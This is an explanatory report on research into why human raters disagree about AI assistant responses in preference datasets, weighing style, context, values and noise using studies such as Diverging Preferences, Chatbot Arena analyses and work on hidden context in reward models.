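# Do users' differing preferences over AI responses reflect style, context or values?

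## What it means for users to disagree about AI responses

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which developers train partly on human preferences. Raters, who may be paid annotators or ordinary users, read two or more responses to the same prompt and say which they prefer. The developer then trains the model to produce more responses like the preferred ones. The prompts, responses and judgements together are called a preference dataset.

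Raters often disagree about which AI response is better. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several raters judged each pair of responses. Raters favoured different responses in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, even after the researchers excluded pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. The reasons for these disagreements matter when personalising an assistant. An assistant can suit each person's taste in length or layout with little harm to others, but suiting each person's moral or political views means giving people different answers to questions that already divide them.

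One prompt in MultiPref asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response says that physically disciplining an animal is not an acceptable way to train it, and the other lists some acceptable ways. If one rater, Ana, chose the refusal and another, Ben, chose the list, their disagreement could have several explanations. Perhaps Ben dislikes lectures and would have been content with the same refusal in a friendlier tone. Perhaps Ben has a large dog that lunges at children and wants to know about leash corrections, while Ana has a kitten. Perhaps Ana thinks it is wrong to hit an animal whatever the result, and Ben does not. Or perhaps Ben was on the fortieth comparison of the afternoon and would have chosen the refusal the next morning. In each case, the dataset would contain the same record of one vote for each response.

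The four stories correspond to four explanations:

- **Style** is the presentation of a response: its length, layout, tone, reading level and use of emoji.
- **Context** is the set of facts about a request and a person's situation that change which response serves them, such as purpose, expertise or location.
- **Contested values** are moral, political, religious or cultural commitments on which people disagree even when they share the facts and the task.
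- **Noise** is variation in a rater's judgements that would not recur if the same comparison came round again.

A thought experiment helps distinguish disagreements over style, context and values. If both responses had the same tone and length, a disagreement over style would disappear. If Ana were in Ben's situation, including the dog, a disagreement over context would disappear. A disagreement over values would remain after both changes.

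The definition of noise here is narrower than some in the literature. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) defines noise as any unwanted variation that obscures an item's true label, and counts unclear guidelines among its causes. But a contested question may have no true label, and unclear guidelines can produce differences that recur every time raters are asked. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the word "helpful", which one rater may read as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as actionable. These raters disagree because they are answering different questions, but retesting would not reveal this, since all three could give the same answers again.

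Noise in the narrow sense is still considerable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of AI responses twice, three days apart, and favoured the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% where they had first called one response much better and 59%, not far above chance, where they had called it slightly better. Ten people is a very small sample, but the result is consistent with Xu and Jurgens's survey of rater disagreement, *Beyond Consensus* (2026), which reports that raters answered inconsistently about a quarter of the time on four language tasks. Even two people with identical preferences would agree with each other only about 68% of the time if each were as inconsistent as those ten.

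### How researchers collect preferences

In pairwise choice, the rater sees two responses and picks one. Some versions also let the rater declare a tie or mark how strong the preference is. Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between the responses of two models, uses pairwise choice. On a rating scale, the rater scores each response separately. HelpSteer2 used a scale of 1 to 5. PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 1,500 people and 21 models, used a slider from 1 to 100, with the number hidden to avoid anchoring raters.

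The rating format affects how much disagreement appears. Xu and Jurgens note that fine-grained scales produce more variation than two-way labels, and scoring responses and choosing between them capture related but distinct judgements. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) distinguishes the options a rater would consistently accept from the one the rater picks when only one is allowed. Two raters who find both responses good may therefore choose different ones without disagreeing.

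It also matters who judges, and how many people judge the same item. In PRISM, the person who wrote the prompt also scored the responses, so the scores reflect a real user's needs, but nobody else scored the same response. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, took prompts from logs of real chatbot use and had three to five people judge each pair of responses, though these raters had to guess what a stranger wanted. The researchers then kept the three judgements that agreed best, and discarded the item if even those were more than two steps apart, reasoning that the task was overly subjective or that raters had missed something. Agreement in the remaining data was 0.89 on weighted kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, who kept the dissenting judgements, got 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.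 The datasets differ in tasks and raters, so the filter may not account for the whole gap. The filter is sensible for training a model on clear signals, but it removes the evidence that anyone studying disagreement needs.

With unfiltered ratings, one person's score gives rather little information about what people in general think of a response. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, took 100 exchanges from PRISM and had about nine new raters score each response on the same kind of slider. For text, the reliability of one rater's score was 0.24, meaning that about a quarter of the variation in individual scores came from differences between responses that raters agreed on. The rest came from a mixture of how generously raters used the slider, their tastes, needs and values, and noise. Averaging the scores for each response raised reliability to 0.74. Nobody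 scored the same response twice, so the data cannot separate a rater's lasting preferences from a passing mood.

### From choices to a reward model

A reward model is a model that developers train on preference data to score responses as raters would. They usually build it by replacing the final layer of a language model with one that outputs a single number, the reward. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the standard link between rewards and choices, the Bradley-Terry model:

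P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the rewards of the two responses, and P(A over B) is the probability that a rater picks A. If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the difference is 1 and the probability is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%. Rewards of 12 and 11 give the same probability, so we can learn only differences in reward from raters' choices. Training infers these differences by adjusting the model until the choices raters made are as probable as possible. If 73 of 100 raters chose A, the best-fitting difference is about 1.

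Those 73 votes could come from a population in which everybody mildly prefers A and picks it 73% of the time, or from one in which 73 people always want A and 27 always want B. The fitted rewards are identical. As Liu and colleagues point out, the formula in its basic form rests on the assumption that all raters share one underlying preference, so whatever moved them (the "hidden context") is lost in the average. The same is true of any pooled model, which developers fit to everyone's preferences together with no information about the individual. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with an audience that divides 51% to 49%. A system that always gives the majority's answer disappoints 49% of people every time, while one that alternates in proportion to the votes disappoints everyone about half the time.

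### A rating as a sum

Barreto and colleagues propose a remedy that also provides a way of thinking about disagreement. They model each person's reward as a weighted sum of features that are the same for everyone. The system learns the features from many raters, then freezes them and estimates a newcomer's weights from a few of that person's choices. The features carry no names. If one sorts them under the headings above, a rating becomes:

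rating = shared quality + (person's taste × response's style) + (request's needs × response's fit) + (person's values × response's content) + noise

Shared quality is whatever all raters reward, such as correct arithmetic. Each product multiplies a weight by a feature. Someone who likes long answers has a positive weight on length, someone who dislikes them has a negative weight, and someone who doesn't care has a weight of zero. Needs depend on both the person and the request, so the same person may have different needs an hour later, while tastes and values tend to stay the same.

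Because these terms are products, a strong conviction adds nothing to a disagreement when the two responses do not differ in the relevant content. For example, a devout rater and a strongly secular one have no religious reason to disagree over which of two fixes to a spreadsheet formula is better.

The sum is a simplification, because somebody may accept length only on subjects they care about, and simple addition can't capture that. The features are also correlated. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added style terms to the Bradley-Terry model behind the Arena's rankings: the difference between two responses in length, and in their use of headers, bold type and lists. Length had by far the largest effect, and several models changed rank after the adjustment for style. The researchers warn, however, that length and substance may rise together,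 as when a model gets the answer right by writing out its reasoning. Their regression also gives each style feature a single weight for all voters, so it measures average taste. If half the voters loved long answers and half hated them, the weight for length would be near zero even though the voters disagreed strongly.

### Why no study yields a universal share

The percentage of disagreement due to values varies with the raters and the responses they compare, so there is no general figure. Disagreement on a pair of responses can be measured as the variance, across raters, of the gap between their two scores. Shared quality doesn't affect this variance, since it is the same for everyone. If the other terms in the sum are independent, their variances add up. The contribution of values is then the variance of values among the raters multiplied by the square of the difference in content between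 the responses. The contributions of style and context are calculated the same way.

In a hypothetical example, tastes, needs and values each have a variance of 1 among the raters, noise has a variance of 1, and the two responses differ by 1 in fit.

| Sample | Style | Context | Values | Noise | Share due to values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses differ by 2 in style, 0.5 in content | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 4% |
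| Responses differ by 0.5 in style, 2 in content | 0.25 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 64% |
| As in the row above, but raters' values vary half as widely | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 31% |

The same people, with the same convictions, rated the responses in the top two rows. Only the responses differ, but the share due to values rises from negligible in the first row to dominant in the second.

Research on aesthetic judgement has faced the same problem. In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) had 95 women rate 100 abstract artworks and 100 male faces twice, a week apart, so that they could separate lasting personal taste from noise. Among the women asked to follow their own taste, personal taste made up about 75% of all taste, personal and shared, for the artworks and about 40% for the faces. Those percentages exclude noise; when it is included, the variation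 specific to one woman's view of one artwork falls to 46% of the total. The raters and method were the same for artworks and faces, so the difference between the two came from the things being rated. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* similarly found that individual differences played a larger part in listeners' impressions when recordings varied naturally than when they were tightly controlled.

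The prompts and responses shown to raters limit which disagreements a dataset can reveal. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, imagine a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, others a secular one. If the model that generates the candidate replies hardly ever writes a religious one, raters won't get to compare the two, and the dataset won't show how deeply people disagree about religion. The selection of prompts has a similar effect. Broukhim and colleagues left out PRISM's deliberately controversial conversations and removed anything offensive or distressing. This suited their question about speech and text, but it left little material on which raters' values would lead them to disagree.

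The choice of people matters just as much. A study that recruits from one country or one profession may narrow the range of values, and so shrink the share of disagreement attributed to them, as in the bottom row of the table. Collecting more judgements from the same raters will not fix this. Barreto and colleagues derive a bound on how much a model's error on its training data can differ from its error in the wider population. With a fixed number of raters, the bound stays above zero even if each rater makes unlimited comparisons. It falls to zero only as the number of raters grows. A reported share can therefore be accurate for the people, prompts and responses that produced it but not for others.

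### Borderline cases

Some features of a response fall under more than one category. Reading level counts as style in the definition above, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues also class "complexity" as style, giving the example of a user who has overheard the term "Schrödinger's cat" and asks what it means. Yet they say such disagreements arise over responses that cater to users with different backgrounds and goals, which are matters of context. A physics student who needs the technical version differs in context from someone who is just curious, while two people who could follow either version but enjoy different ones differ in taste.

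Disagreements over refusals are harder to classify as style, context or values, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues put them in a separate category. In one example, raters split over a request for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government, which one model refused and another answered enthusiastically. A rater may think a machine should not touch the subject (values), or may see the request as legitimate work by a game designer (context). Raters also split between two responses that both decline or correct the user, and these may differ only in tone.

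Raters can even disagree with themselves about hedged answers. Ghafouri and colleagues found one who gave the same neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" a score of 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The researchers suspect that the score depended on whether the rater saw the answer as balanced or evasive, since it could be read either way. A consistent preference for blunt answers would be a matter of style, and a belief that an assistant should take a stand on public figures would be a contested value, but a 33-point change in one rater's score for the same answer is at least partly noise.

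### The main views

The style view is that most disagreements reflect individual taste in things like length and format, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues' analysis largely supports it. The context view is that people disagree mainly because a prompt leaves out what each of them needs, so an assistant that knew more about their situations could satisfy them all. Zhang, Milli and colleagues defend the values view, which is that people want responses that express different values, and that most datasets hide this because the responses they offer are so alike. Ghafouri and colleagues are sceptical of all three views. They argue that many ratings reflect no real preference, having found a rater who scored an identical exchange of hellos at 10, 50 and 100. They think researchers should establish whether people have stable preferences before personalising responses to them.

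## The case that most disagreement is about style

The simplest argument for the style view is that almost any two AI responses to the same prompt differ in length, layout or tone, while far fewer pairs differ in moral or political content.

### Reading the disputed pairs

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues tried to work out why raters disagreed about pairs of responses in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In MultiPref, which contains about 10,000 pairs, four raters compared the responses in each pair. They could choose either response or call a tie, and they marked whether a preference was slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, which contains about 12,000 pairs, three to five raters scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. The researchers subtracted one response's score from the other's to get a preference, counting a gap of one point as slight and a gap of two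 or more as significant. They also restored the pairs with the most disagreement, which the public release of HelpSteer2 had left out.

The shares of 39% for MultiPref and 24% for HelpSteer2 include every split in which at least one rater had more than a slight preference. If each response must have at least one rater who significantly prefers it, the shares fall to 11% and 15%. In most of MultiPref's disputes, therefore, only one side or neither had a rater with a significant preference, as one might expect if people were disagreeing about layout.

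The researchers read 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes in four groups. A pair could have more than one cause. To check the list, three of them separately labelled another 50 pairs from each dataset. When only identical sets of labels counted as agreement, their kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, which gave partial credit for overlapping labels, was 0.68 and 0.62. So the categories are usable, but even the people who devised them often disagreed about which ones applied.

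The version published in 2025 at ICML, a machine-learning conference, gives these frequencies among diverging pairs:

| Group | Cause | What the raters split over | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecification | Different valid readings of the prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Verbosity | Amount of detail, explanation or examples | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | Paragraphs, lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
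| Style | Aesthetic taste | Creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | A refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | A refusal on grounds of inability | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Comply vs. refuse | One response helps, the other declines | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Refuse vs. refuse | Two ways of declining or correcting the user | 20% | 0% |
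| Errors | Errors | Invented facts, broken output and mistakes | 14% | 24% |

Verbosity is the most common source of disagreement in both datasets. In one example, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response discusses six factors in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. In another example, two responses compare the hot pots of Chongqing and Chengdu, one in a numbered list and one under headings. Moral convictions seem unlikely to explain why raters would disagree over either pair.

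Because a pair can have several causes, the columns add up to 161% and 162%, and we can't add the four style rows (108% for HelpSteer2) to find the share of disputes that involve style. Zhang and colleagues say that factors such as complexity, verbosity or underspecified prompts influenced over 75% of disagreements. If that figure covers only style and underspecified tasks, subtracting the 20% or 22% of pairs with underspecified tasks leaves style involved in at least 53%. This is still a majority, but style may have been only one of several causes in many of those pairs.

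Raters' explanations partly support the finding about length. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a companion dataset, raters wrote a justification for each choice, and the researchers counted the words in these justifications. Words about length, such as "concise" and "thorough", were more common than words about coherence, which surprised the researchers. Words about complexity appeared in only 0.6% of justifications. Because the justifications include choices on which raters agreed, they show that people notice length, but not that they disagree about it.

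### Tastes in Arena votes

A few hundred pairs are too few to show how widely users' tastes vary. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) studied this in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, using 115,396 English-language votes from Chatbot Arena (now Arena). The votes were cast in the summer of 2024 and from April to July 2025. Each voter wrote a prompt and saw responses from two randomly chosen, unnamed models, then picked one, declared a tie or rejected both.

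The researchers fitted a random-coefficients choice model, a method economists have used to study demand for cars and breakfast cereal. The model gives each response a utility for each voter, much like the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula. This utility includes a weighted sum of thirteen features of presentation, among them length, lists, bold type, tables, emoji, links, reading ease and hedging. It also includes a penalty for inaccuracy, based on a score from 0 to 10 from another language model. A constant for each AI model captures whatever else makes its responses popular, and a random shock covers everything the other terms miss.

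The style weights can differ between voters, unlike the rewards in the basic Bradley-Terry formula. Each weight consists of an average, an adjustment for the kind of prompt, and a personal deviation. The researchers assume that the deviations follow a bell curve across voters, and they estimate its width but not any particular voter's weights.

Researchers can measure the spread of tastes without following individual voters, because the spread affects the pattern of votes. Suppose one of two responses is more accurate and also has a table. If everybody mildly likes tables, the table should help that response win. If half of voters love tables and half hate them, the table will drive away some voters who would otherwise have chosen that response for its accuracy. If the less accurate response has the table instead, it will win more votes than its accuracy alone would earn. When tastes are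 split this way, accuracy decides fewer votes whichever response has the table, and a shared liking for tables can't explain that.

The weight on tables averages 0.16, with a standard deviation of 0.78. For a user with average tastes, adding a table to one of two otherwise identical responses raises its chance of winning from 50% to 1 / (1 + exp(−0.16)), or 54%. But a weight of zero is only 0.16 / 0.78, or about 0.21, standard deviations below the average. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 42% of users fall below zero and would rather have the response without the table.

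The same calculation works for other features:

| Feature | Average weight | Standard deviation | Users with the opposite taste to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 0.16 | 0.78 | 42% prefer none |
| Emoji | 0.10 | 0.99 | 46% prefer none |
| Link | −0.06 | 1.5 | about 48% like links |
| Length (per standard deviation) | 0.39 | 0.30 | 9% prefer shorter |

Tastes in tables, emoji and links run in opposite directions, and users differ most over links, whose average weight is close to zero.

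Nearly everyone likes longer responses, other things being equal, and only 9% prefer shorter ones. Verbosity is still the most common cause of disputes because some people like length much more than others, so one voter will accept a less accurate response for being fuller while another will not. The advantage of length also depends on the prompt. A response one standard deviation longer than the alternative wins 60% of the time on an average prompt, and 66% on prompts that score one standard deviation higher on one of the three scales the researchers used to describe prompts.

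Accuracy still has the largest effect on votes. When two responses are otherwise alike, a voter with average tastes picks one that scores 7 out of 10 for accuracy over one that scores 3 about 73% of the time. But the style view is only about what voters disagree on, which may not be what matters most to voters in general.

### What serving those tastes might be worth

Fradkin and colleagues then estimated how much an assistant could gain by catering to these differences. They drew simulated users from the estimated distribution of tastes and calculated which responses each would choose, so no real users voted on the results. For each of 4,916 prompts, the researchers gathered one response from each of ten models. They compared various ways of choosing among these responses with always serving Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model with the highest average utility.

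A system that picks the best response to each prompt for the average user has a predicted win rate of 54%. This rises to 65% when the system also knows the individual user's tastes, and that knowledge accounts for 69% of the total gain in utility. If the system has to learn those tastes from 40 of the user's earlier choices, it wins 60% of the time.

A simpler method works about as well. The researchers turned each simulated user's strongest tastes into at most four plain instructions, such as to keep the answer short or leave out emoji, and added them to the prompt for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a test of 100 users and 100 prompts, the steered responses won 68% of the time. They won only 49% of the time when judged by the average user's tastes, so the instructions helped by suiting the individual user rather than by improving the responses for everyone.

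These results suggest that a few sentences about layout could please users more than a choice of ten models, which seems like strong practical support for the style view. But the simulated users care only about what the researchers put into the model. They are defined by their tastes in links and tables, so a system that adjusts links and tables is almost certain to please them. Links alone account for 42% of the gain from steering, and the simulated users value a link whether or not it works. If links were worth nothing to anyone, the predicted win rate for steering would fall from 68% to 61%.

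Studies of identifiable voters avoid simulation, but they have far fewer votes per person. Garbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, ranked AI models separately for each of 115 active Arena users and compared these rankings with the overall one. With Bradley-Terry scores, the average correlation was 0.04, so the overall ranking was almost useless for predicting a typical user's own. With Elo ratings, a scoring method from chess, it was 0.43. The users' tastes were the same in both calculations, so at least part of the apparent difference between users depends on the scoring method. The researchers also found that style and topic together helped predict a user's ranking, and a person's choice of topics may reflect their needs as much as their tastes.

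### Programmers' disagreements about working code

The style view gets some support from programming, where moral values are hardly at stake. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) asked 73 software experts to compare pairs of Python programs that solved the same problem. The programs in each pair differed mainly in one respect: how many comments they had, how far they were divided into functions, how readable they were, or how much computing time and memory they needed. Three experts rated each of the 2,944 pairs from 0 (strongly prefer the first program) to 5 (strongly prefer the second).

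On average, two experts' ratings of the same pair differed by 1.74 points. The gap was smallest for readability, at 1.49, and largest for commenting, at 1.93. Two people who picked numbers from 0 to 5 at random would differ by 1.94 on average, so one expert's rating for commenting was almost useless for predicting another's. Politics and religion have no bearing on how many comments a program that generates Fibonacci numbers needs, yet one expert strongly preferred the heavily commented version of such a program and the other two preferred the sparse one.

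These disagreements were not necessarily all matters of taste. An average gap so close to the random one could come from strong, opposite tastes or from careless rating, and we can't tell which without repeat ratings. Some experts also had different situations in mind. One expert, choosing between two ways of finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, preferred the more efficient one because a large input would make the other call itself too many times. An expert who pictured only small inputs would have had less reason to care. Mokhova and colleagues surveyed 25 engineers, who said that a project's requirements influence all four kinds of choice. The study does show that people can disagree heavily without any conflict of values, but it doesn't show how often that happens in ordinary conversations with an assistant.

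### Problems with the case

The main weakness of *Diverging Preferences* is that the researchers inferred the raters' reasons by comparing each pair of responses and judging which differences had probably mattered. This method favours style, because the responses show differences in length but not the raters' convictions. If a rater rejected a long response because it moralised, someone reading the pair later could easily attribute the disagreement to verbosity. The list of causes also has no heading for values. The pair about physically disciplining a pet appears under safety refusals, though people might well disagree about it on moral grounds.

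The choice of prompts affects the results at least as much. Both datasets consist mainly of requests from real users, and most such requests are mundane. Among the Arena prompts that Fradkin and colleagues sorted by topic, 38% were requests for information, 19% for help with writing, 16% for practical guidance and 13% for code. Prompts like these give people little chance to disagree over contested values. Even when a prompt touches on a divisive subject, the responses being compared may take similar positions.

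The refusal rows of the table show how much the kind of disagreement in a dataset depends on where its prompts come from. A pair can't be both "comply vs. refuse" and "refuse vs. refuse", so we can add those two rows. Together, they account for at least 25% of MultiPref's disputes and 4% of HelpSteer2's. Much of the gap is probably because MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's Harmless dataset, which was made for training assistants to avoid harm. Dataset builders can also lower the figure by filtering. When Wang and colleagues built HelpSteer3-Preference, a successor to HelpSteer2, they removed prompts and responses that involved harmful or illegal content, bias or stereotypes, which are some of the subjects on which values are most likely to divide people.

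How often a kind of disagreement occurs is also a poor guide to how sharp it is. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict the spread of raters' scores for a response, on a scale from 1 to 5, so that it could flag responses likely to get both very high and very low scores. They ran it on five leading models' responses to the prompts in WildBench, a test set drawn from real conversations, and read the 50 prompts it rated most divisive. In 21 of them (42%), the dispute was over whether to comply or refuse, and in another eight the task was underspecified. In the random sample from HelpSteer2, the dataset used to train the reward model, only 4% of disputes were over whether to comply or refuse. The two sets of prompts differ, and the 50 cases rest on a model's predictions, but the contrast suggests that disagreements over refusals are less common and sharper than disagreements over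 style. The sharper disagreements may matter more to someone deciding how to personalise an assistant.

Noise is another difficulty. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than rater errors, but their analysis has no repeat judgements to test this. The ten people who judged pairs twice for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* chose the same response 68% of the time. We would expect that figure if each person picked their real favourite 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Four such raters with identical tastes would split on 59% of pairs, more than the 39% that diverged in MultiPref.

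This shows that noise could explain many of MultiPref's disputes, though it doesn't prove that noise explains most of them, because MultiPref's raters may well have been more consistent than those ten people and its figure leaves out the mildest splits. If raters had split over a pair by chance, someone looking for the reason would have found a difference in length and attributed the split to it.

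The Arena study doesn't depend on interpreting raters' motives, but none of its variables measures the moral or political content of a response. If voters chose a response because it shared their view of abortion, the effect would appear in another term of the statistical model, such as the constant for that AI model, a style feature that correlated with that view, or the random shock.

The shock is large compared with style. We can calculate each style feature's contribution with the variance formula from the previous section (variance of the weight × average squared difference between the responses). For emoji, the variance of the weight is 0.99², or 0.98. About 11% of responses contain emoji, so if the two responses in a pair were unrelated, exactly one would contain emoji about 20% of the time. Emoji therefore contribute 0.98 × 0.20, or about 0.19. Length contributes 0.18, links 0.17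 and tables 0.07, and all thirteen features together contribute about 1.0. The shock contributes 3.3, a value that follows from the logistic form of the model.

On this rough calculation, tastes in the measured features would account for less than a quarter of the variance even if only style and the shock divided voters. The real share is probably smaller, because two responses to the same prompt tend to be similar in length and layout, and voters also differ in how much they care about accuracy. The researchers estimate that 16% give it no weight. But Fradkin and colleagues acknowledge that the shock may not be pure noise and could include systematic preferences and features of responses that they did not model. Some of these could be subtler matters of style, such as humour, and others could be needs or values. The Arena votes are therefore good evidence that users have strong and opposite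 tastes in presentation, but not that such tastes cause most disagreement.

Some of the measured spread may also lie within people rather than between them. The researchers treated each vote as if it came from a different person, because Arena links only some votes to the same voter, and mostly within one sitting. Someone might want a table when comparing phones and plain prose when writing to a bereaved friend, and in the data this person would look like two users with opposite tastes. The adjustment for the kind of prompt should catch some of these cases, but it summarises each prompt in only three numbers and can't reflect anything the user left out of the prompt. An assistant that learned "this user likes tables" from the phone comparison would serve the same person badly on the message to the friend. Fradkin and colleagues assume in all their predictions for personalised routing and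 steering that a user's tastes stay the same from one prompt to the next, and they say that testing this would take repeated choices by the same users over a longer period.

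## The case that most disagreement comes from context

Someone whose taste stays the same may still want a table for one task and plain prose for another, because they need different things from the two responses. On the context view, most disagreements between people also come from different needs. Two raters may prefer different answers to "Is coffee good for you?" because one has high blood pressure, and they would agree if both had it or neither did.

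In *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024), Malaviya, Chang and colleagues use the coffee question as an example of an underspecified query, which leaves out facts that a good answer depends on. They sampled 3,580 queries from five datasets used to test language models. Three models all judged that 1,881 of these queries (53%) needed more context. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues attributed a much smaller share of disputes, 20% to 22%, to underspecification. The figures are compatible because a missing fact causes a dispute only when the two responses suit different versions of the facts. The lower figure may also be too low, because raters' circumstances, like their convictions, aren't visible in the responses.

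### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as any information that affects raters' choices but that the reward model doesn't receive. In the paper's example, the hidden context is a student's family income. A company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions and asks its customers which responses they find helpful. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Poorer students then lose information they depend on.

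A simpler example shows how hidden context can make strong preferences look weak. Suppose there are two correct explanations of how noise-cancelling headphones work, one simple and one technical. Beginners are 60% of users and choose the simple explanation 90% of the time. Experts are the other 40% and choose the technical one 90% of the time. The simple explanation's share of the votes is:

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

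A pooled model learns from this 58% that the simple explanation is only slightly better, with a Bradley-Terry reward difference of 0.32. This makes users appear nearly indifferent, though almost all of them have a clear preference. A model given each user's expertise learns a difference of 2.2 in favour of the simple explanation for beginners, and an equal difference the other way for experts. It predicts 90% of choices correctly, compared with 58% for the pooled model. Two users picked at random agree 51% of the time, but two beginners agree 82% of the time. The users' values don't differ, and a beginner who studied acoustics would start to choose as the experts do.

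With more than two responses, a pooled model can also favour the wrong one. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, given unlimited votes on randomly chosen pairs, standard preference learning ranks responses by their Borda count, named after a voting rule. A response's Borda count is the average share of votes it wins against the alternatives. Suppose we add a layered explanation, which starts simply and then goes into technical detail, and suppose that everyone now always picks the response that is more useful to them:

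| Explanation | Usefulness to beginners (60%) | Usefulness to experts (40%) | Average usefulness | Average share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 10 | 0 | 6 | 60% |
| Layered | 8 | 8 | 8 | 50% |
| Technical | 0 | 10 | 4 | 40% |

The layered explanation is the most useful on average, but the simple one has the highest Borda count. The votes record which response each person preferred but not by how much, so an expert's large loss from the simple explanation counts no more than a beginner's small gain. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such votes, however many votes it has.

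However, the result applies to every kind of disagreement, because hidden context in their sense is much broader than context as this report uses the term. It includes a rater's identity, the criteria they applied and even momentary errors. The arithmetic of the headphones example would be the same if 60% of users liked short answers and 40% liked long ones, or if the two groups followed different religions. A jump in accuracy from 58% to 90% would show that the hidden variable matters, but not whether it is a need, a taste or a value.

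The method that gives their paper its title has the same limitation. It predicts a range of scores for each response, and a wide range can reveal missing information. The researchers tried it on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version of the method, the visible text accounted for 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the researchers combined the two without recording which criterion applied. The drop shows that information is missing but doesn't identify it, and we know it is the criterion only because the researchers had removed it.

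### Telling raters what the user needs

A more direct test is to supply the missing facts and see whether raters then agree. Malaviya and colleagues had language models write follow-up questions and answers for each underspecified query, such as "Do you have hypertension?" and "Yes." For a query about a trip to Switzerland, the questions covered budget, preferred activities and companions. Three people then judged each pair of responses under one of three conditions: no context, context beside responses written without it, or context beside responses written to fit it. Each condition covered 100 queries for each pair of AI models.

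| Models compared | No context | Context for judges only | Context for judges and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 71% | 75% | 76% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 66% | 71% | 75% |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 71% | 74% | 74% |

The percentages are the average share of judges who gave the most popular verdict on a pair. Agreement rose in every row, though only the increase from 66% to 75% was statistically significant. The measure overstates agreement, because two of three judges will often match by luck. If judges declared a tie 10% of the time and otherwise tossed a coin, they would score about 69%. Context therefore seems to have raised agreement from roughly chance to modestly above it, leaving much of the disagreement in place.

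Two other results fit the context view better. When the responses fitted the context, ties rose from 4% to 20% of majority verdicts for Claude and Llama. People have less to disagree about when both responses meet their needs. Judges who saw the context also based their reasons less on surface features, such as tone, length and formatting, and more on content, a shift of about 5 to 7 percentage points. Raters who don't know what a stranger needs may fall back on surface features, so datasets built by paying people to judge responses to strangers' prompts may exaggerate the role of style.

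Later studies confirm that people can agree about a situation and still disagree about the response. For *PairPref* (2026), two annotators judged whether a preference the user had expressed earlier applied in each of 400 situations, and they agreed in 99% of cases. But when they marked which of several candidate replies were acceptable, their lists matched exactly in only 62%, though a single difference counted as a mismatch. Annotators for *BenchPreS* (2026) disagreed about whether a distinctive formatting style suited formal communication, even when the setting was the same. The benchmark excludes such cases to keep its labels clear, which also removes some evidence of differences in taste that context doesn't explain.

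Context can even reduce agreement. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), human judges agreed 94% of the time on ordinary prompts but 40% of the time on prompts with a particular user's requirements added. The 40% figure comes from a very small sample and varies enormously within it. Still, the paper's explanation is plausible: the judges had longer responses to read and more requirements to track, and they had to judge from the viewpoint of someone whose preferences they might not share. Knowing the facts also cannot stop raters from contradicting themselves, as they did in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*.

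Missing context can also hide differences between users that ought to produce disagreement. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran et al., 2025) collected health and financial advice from three leading models and had another model rate its safety from 1 to 7. The judge rated the advice at about 5 (safe) when it had no information about the user, but rated the same advice at about 3 (somewhat unsafe) when told that the user was highly vulnerable, for example because of debt, illness or isolation. Adding up to five facts about the user to the prompt did not close the gap, whether they were facts people said they would be likely to disclose or facts professionals considered most relevant. The scores come from a model, not from the users themselves, but they suggest that raters who all picture an average user may agree on advice that would serve some users badly.

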